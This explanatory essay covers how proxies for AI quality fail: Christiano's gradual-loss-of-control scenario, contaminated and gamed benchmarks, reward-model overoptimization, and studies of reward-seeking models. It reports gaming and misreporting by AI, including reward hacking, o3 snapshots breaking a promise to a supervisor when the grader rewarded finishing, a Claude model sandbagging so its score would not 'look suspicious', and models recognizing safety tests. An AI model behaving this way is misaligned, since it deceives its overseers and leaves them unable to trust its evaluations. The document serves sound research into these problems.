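Suppose the city uses an AI auditor to check the police figures. Someone has to judge the auditor. If the city keeps the auditors whose reports satisfy officials and residents, it will tend to keep auditors who find little wrong. A second auditor to check the first would need judging too. The chain ends only where a person can directly check what the figures are supposed to measure, for instance by talking to people who have been burgled. In Christiano's scenario, such checks become less and less adequate.

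So the second premise, that users notice, fails first, and the third, that they are free to drop the signal, fails later. States that slow down their use of AI fall behind economically and militarily, and the many systems pursuing simple goals resist large attempts at reform. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared such systems to employees who have become much more powerful than their employer. The employer has nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop any attempt to undo the change.

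There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano expects people to get richer for some time, and thinks well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano didn't present this as the most likely future, though. Christiano's median expectation in 2019, given in the comments under the post, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

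### Hanson's reply and later ones

In his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson grants that people will lose something to AI agents whose work they can't fully observe. But he argues that if agents do twice as much for us, we plausibly lose about twice as much through their failures and still come out ahead.

For example, suppose human advisers produce 100 for a client, who loses a fifth of it because the advisers don't fully serve the client's interests. The client keeps 80. If AI advisers produce 200 and the client still loses a fifth, the client keeps 160. The client is worse off than with human advisers only if the share lost rises above 60%. Christiano's scenario requires losses to grow much faster than output, and Hanson finds no support for that in the economics of agency.

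In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected that the standard models assume that the employer, as well as the agents, is perfectly rational. Hanson accepts that lacking an adviser's information causes trouble, and a person who can't follow the adviser's reasoning is in much the same position. Hanson answered that some models pair a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent, and that the losses in them aren't huge.

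Christiano also answered Hanson's example of the twelve-year-old monarch. If the neighbouring kingdom gets much cleverer ministers, the child has to leave more and more decisions to clever ministers too, just to keep up. The child may be right to choose them and still lose control of the kingdom. This answer makes the third premise the main point of disagreement. Hanson's argument works best if people can compare agents and replace the bad ones, which could be hard if most of the available agents are copies of a few AI models, since copies may fail in the same way and coordinate easily.

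Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought a long period of slow drift was unlikely. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate people into clicking. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he thought they would lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expects the fourth premise to hold if people still have control, because AI itself would supply the better signal. Christiano's auditor problem also applies here, since people would have to recognize which AI was well behaved before relying on it to improve the rest.

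Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined an AI that had to reduce the crime rate and did so by making crime report forms longer. People would quickly notice and fix the problem. The failure was just as obvious in an early case, when the mathematician George Dantzig used a standard optimization method he had invented to plan his own diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he ruled out vinegar, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day.

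Hobson expected many such patches before the AI found a method nobody would notice, and thought the resulting harm would be no worse than that of modern capitalism. But the example also shows the main problem with the second premise. Each patch removes a method that people could see, so the remaining methods are on average harder to see. A long record of successful corrections is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be that people will catch the next failure.

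### How benchmarks stop working

Optimists about replacing failed measures have their best case in AI with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. Anyone can stop using a benchmark, researchers can build a new one in months, and the field has already replaced many. But gaming is only one of at least three reasons benchmarks stop being useful.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018, saturated quickly. Models passed its human baseline in little more than a year, which left them little room to improve. Researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models passed its human baseline in January 2021. If a benchmark saturates because models have learned to do the tasks, users need a harder test, but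 the ability the old one measured has improved.

*Contamination* means that a model was trained on some of a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are available online. Gaming is deliberate, but it also raises scores, so a user who sees only the scores can't tell which is happening.

### SWE-bench Verified

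For about a year and a half, AI developers used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of twelve open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

The benchmark was already a replacement for the original 2023 SWE-bench, which had vague problem descriptions and tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this version too.

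OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. For instance, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description.

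That makes about 82 flawed problems out of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score roughly 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The true limit may be lower, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, or somewhat higher, since a model could occasionally guess what a flawed test required. But as scores approach this limit, further gains are increasingly likely to come from memory.

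OpenAI had seen signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, equivalent to six percentage points on the benchmark. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from the release notes for a later version of the software.

The company then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem to see what they had memorized. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This shows that contamination was widespread, but not how much of each model's score it explains.

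The second premise held here within eighteen months. But OpenAI was unusually well placed to notice the problem because it had made the benchmark and could read its own model's reasoning, which a company choosing between programming tools could not have done. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, an independent research group, now also labels the benchmark "flawed".

OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. OpenAI also points to tests such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. These tests should stay informative for longer but need far more work. Users therefore recovered some information by moving to a third version of the same test in under three years, but the effort required is rising.

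The fifth premise is easier to satisfy for programming than for most of the goods in Christiano's examples. Developers can sell a model that programs well, and customers find out fairly soon if the code doesn't run, so developers had a reason to improve programming ability whatever the benchmark rewarded. Customers get no similar feedback on whether a model has improved their judgement about how to vote.

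### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, tried to solve the problem of fixed test questions by having none. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model has a strength π and model *i* beats model *j* with probability

π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three out of four votes. The ranking became very influential with journalists and AI companies.

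*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on two million of these comparisons to show how companies could game the Arena. The Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten in early 2025, and academic labs had none.

Publishing only the best of many scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose random variation in the votes gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The higher-scoring of two identical versions will then score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high. New votes after publication would gradually remove this error, but if the versions really differ, they wouldn't remove the advantage of having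 picked the one that Arena visitors like best.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The study's simulations also show a large advantage from submitting multiple versions, but its estimates of the size are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for twenty.

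Companies could also learn from Arena's data what visitors ask. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than 30% combined. Past prompts help predict future ones because visitors repeat some of them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by training three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena. On a test made from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, those two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively.

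The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the general skill. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a model trained on real people's questions may be more useful to people who ask similar ones, even if it has gained no factual knowledge. The test also used another model to judge the answers, so it doesn't directly show which ones people would have preferred.

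Some of the ranking's problems involved no gaming. The mix of prompts kept changing. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Arena had also almost stopped showing visitors 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

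Researchers at Cohere, a smaller AI company competing in the ranking, learned about the private testing after asking the organizers in November 2024 why visitors saw Cohere's model so rarely. Ordinary readers of the ranking had almost no way of finding out. The Arena published its policy in December, and the full study appeared in April 2025. Cohere had an interest in the result, as the study acknowledges, although researchers from several universities also took part.

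Singh and colleagues proposed reforming the Arena rather than abandoning it, by having it publish every score, limit private versions to perhaps three per company and apply the same rules to everyone. These changes would make the votes more informative. But a vote would still record only which answer a visitor liked, and as Christiano's example about voting for Alice suggests, people may like an answer because it is persuasive.

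### Retraining a reward model

Developers also use people's preferences in training, where they can replace a failed proxy more easily than a school can replace an exam. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. This reward model is the proxy. They then train the language model, which is the performer, to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

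In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

The simplest way to optimize is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest rating. For this method the true score roughly follows

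*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The size of the early gains depends on α, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to *d* = 4 and the true score there is 2. Further optimization still does harm eventually, and a developer who sees only the reward model's ratings can't tell where the peak is.

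The obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this with simulated preferences in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over several rounds, the reward models came closer to the true preferences and over-optimization tended to decrease, which is good evidence that replacing a failed measure helps. But the improvement got smaller with each round, so retraining approached a limit.

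The language model's earlier training also mattered. Starting each round from the original model worked reliably but limited how far training could go. Models started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization, so a better proxy didn't always undo habits learned under the old one. Unlike a hospital or a student, a model can be discarded and replaced with a saved copy, so developers can solve this problem by starting again.

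In both studies, however, the simulated judge's preferences are fixed and correct by definition. Real people can prefer a convincing wrong answer, and a new reward model trained on their fresh comparisons will then learn the same mistake. Retraining brings the reward model closer to people's judgements but doesn't correct any difference between those judgements and the underlying good. Christiano described an extreme case in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Developers might train AI to bring about outcomes that look acceptable to people on video, and the videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

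### Performers that pursue whatever the grader rewards

In these experiments, the language model has to find each new reward model's mistakes by trial and error, so a replacement stays useful for some time. A model that worked out what its grader would reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*, could skip much of the search.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simple program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned a high reward. The program was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model might also consider cheating on tests of its code and decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers intended.

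The second kind of model is a problem for users because it scores the same as one that is trying to do what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
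2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents need two authorities because a model that learns about only one may infer what the others want. In an early trial, the researchers used a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. When they told it about an invented European law on programming style, it followed the law, reasoning that the leadership would want it to. With two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was meant to please.

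Højmark and colleagues then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Many of the tests involved choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed much less.

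In one test of honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The last row gives the optimist some support. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did. A better proxy produced better behaviour, as the fifth premise requires. But this works only for what the grader rewards, not for the unmeasured part of the underlying good, and only where the model expects a grader. Where it expects none, its good behaviour during training gives users little evidence of how it will behave.

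Reward-seeking also undermines the replacement of signals more directly than ordinary gaming does. A new signal helps its users mainly until performers learn to game it, and the American job-training centres took time to learn how to use the 90-day rule. A performer that already pursues whatever the grader rewards would follow each new proxy as soon as it understood it, so there would be no delay if it understood immediately.

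Developers usually deal with a bad proxy by training on a wider range of cases, including some where the proxy doesn't match what it was meant to measure. This may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new cases gets full reward there too, so training does not push it to change. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training may teach the model more about graders without changing what it pursues.

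Wider training might even make the problem worse, because reward-seeking can help on every kind of task, while a special trick helps on only one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts during training, and a strategy becomes 1% more common with each attempt on which it would have worked. Reward-seeking would work on all 1,000 but starts out only a thousandth as common as the special tricks.

With two kinds of task, each trick works on 500 attempts and becomes 145 times as common. Reward-seeking becomes about 21,000 times as common, but it started out so much rarer that it is still only a seventh as common as each trick. With ten kinds of task, each trick works on 100 attempts and becomes 2.7 times as common. Reward-seeking then ends up nearly eight times as common as each trick.

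*Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and reaches a similar conclusion. With varied enough training, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, which likewise predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

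Doing what the developers intend works across many tasks, just as reward-seeking does. If graders always reward what the developers intend, variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage. The advantage comes from tasks where graders reward something else, so the prediction is most worrying for developers whose graders make many mistakes. They can reduce that advantage by making their graders more accurate, even if a more accurate grader can't reveal which strategy a model is using.

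The evidence for reward-seeking is still limited. OpenAI never released the snapshots, o3 is now an old model, and the upward trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The researchers also changed the models' beliefs with about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of extra training, which falls well short of showing that a model will adapt as soon as it is given a new grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

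Højmark and colleagues collect some further evidence from developers' reports on newer models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was considering a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models also often recognize safety tests, which makes the tests less informative, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected some results.

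The method of swapped beliefs is a new signal, and a fairly good one, because a model has trouble recognizing that its answers will show whom it is trying to please. It could lose that advantage if developers rewarded models for doing well on it, much as private ratings inflated once they affected workers' chances of being hired. Developers can instead use the results to decide how to change the training, without making the score part of the reward. They would still select for high scores, though more slowly, whenever they kept the training methods that produced the best results.
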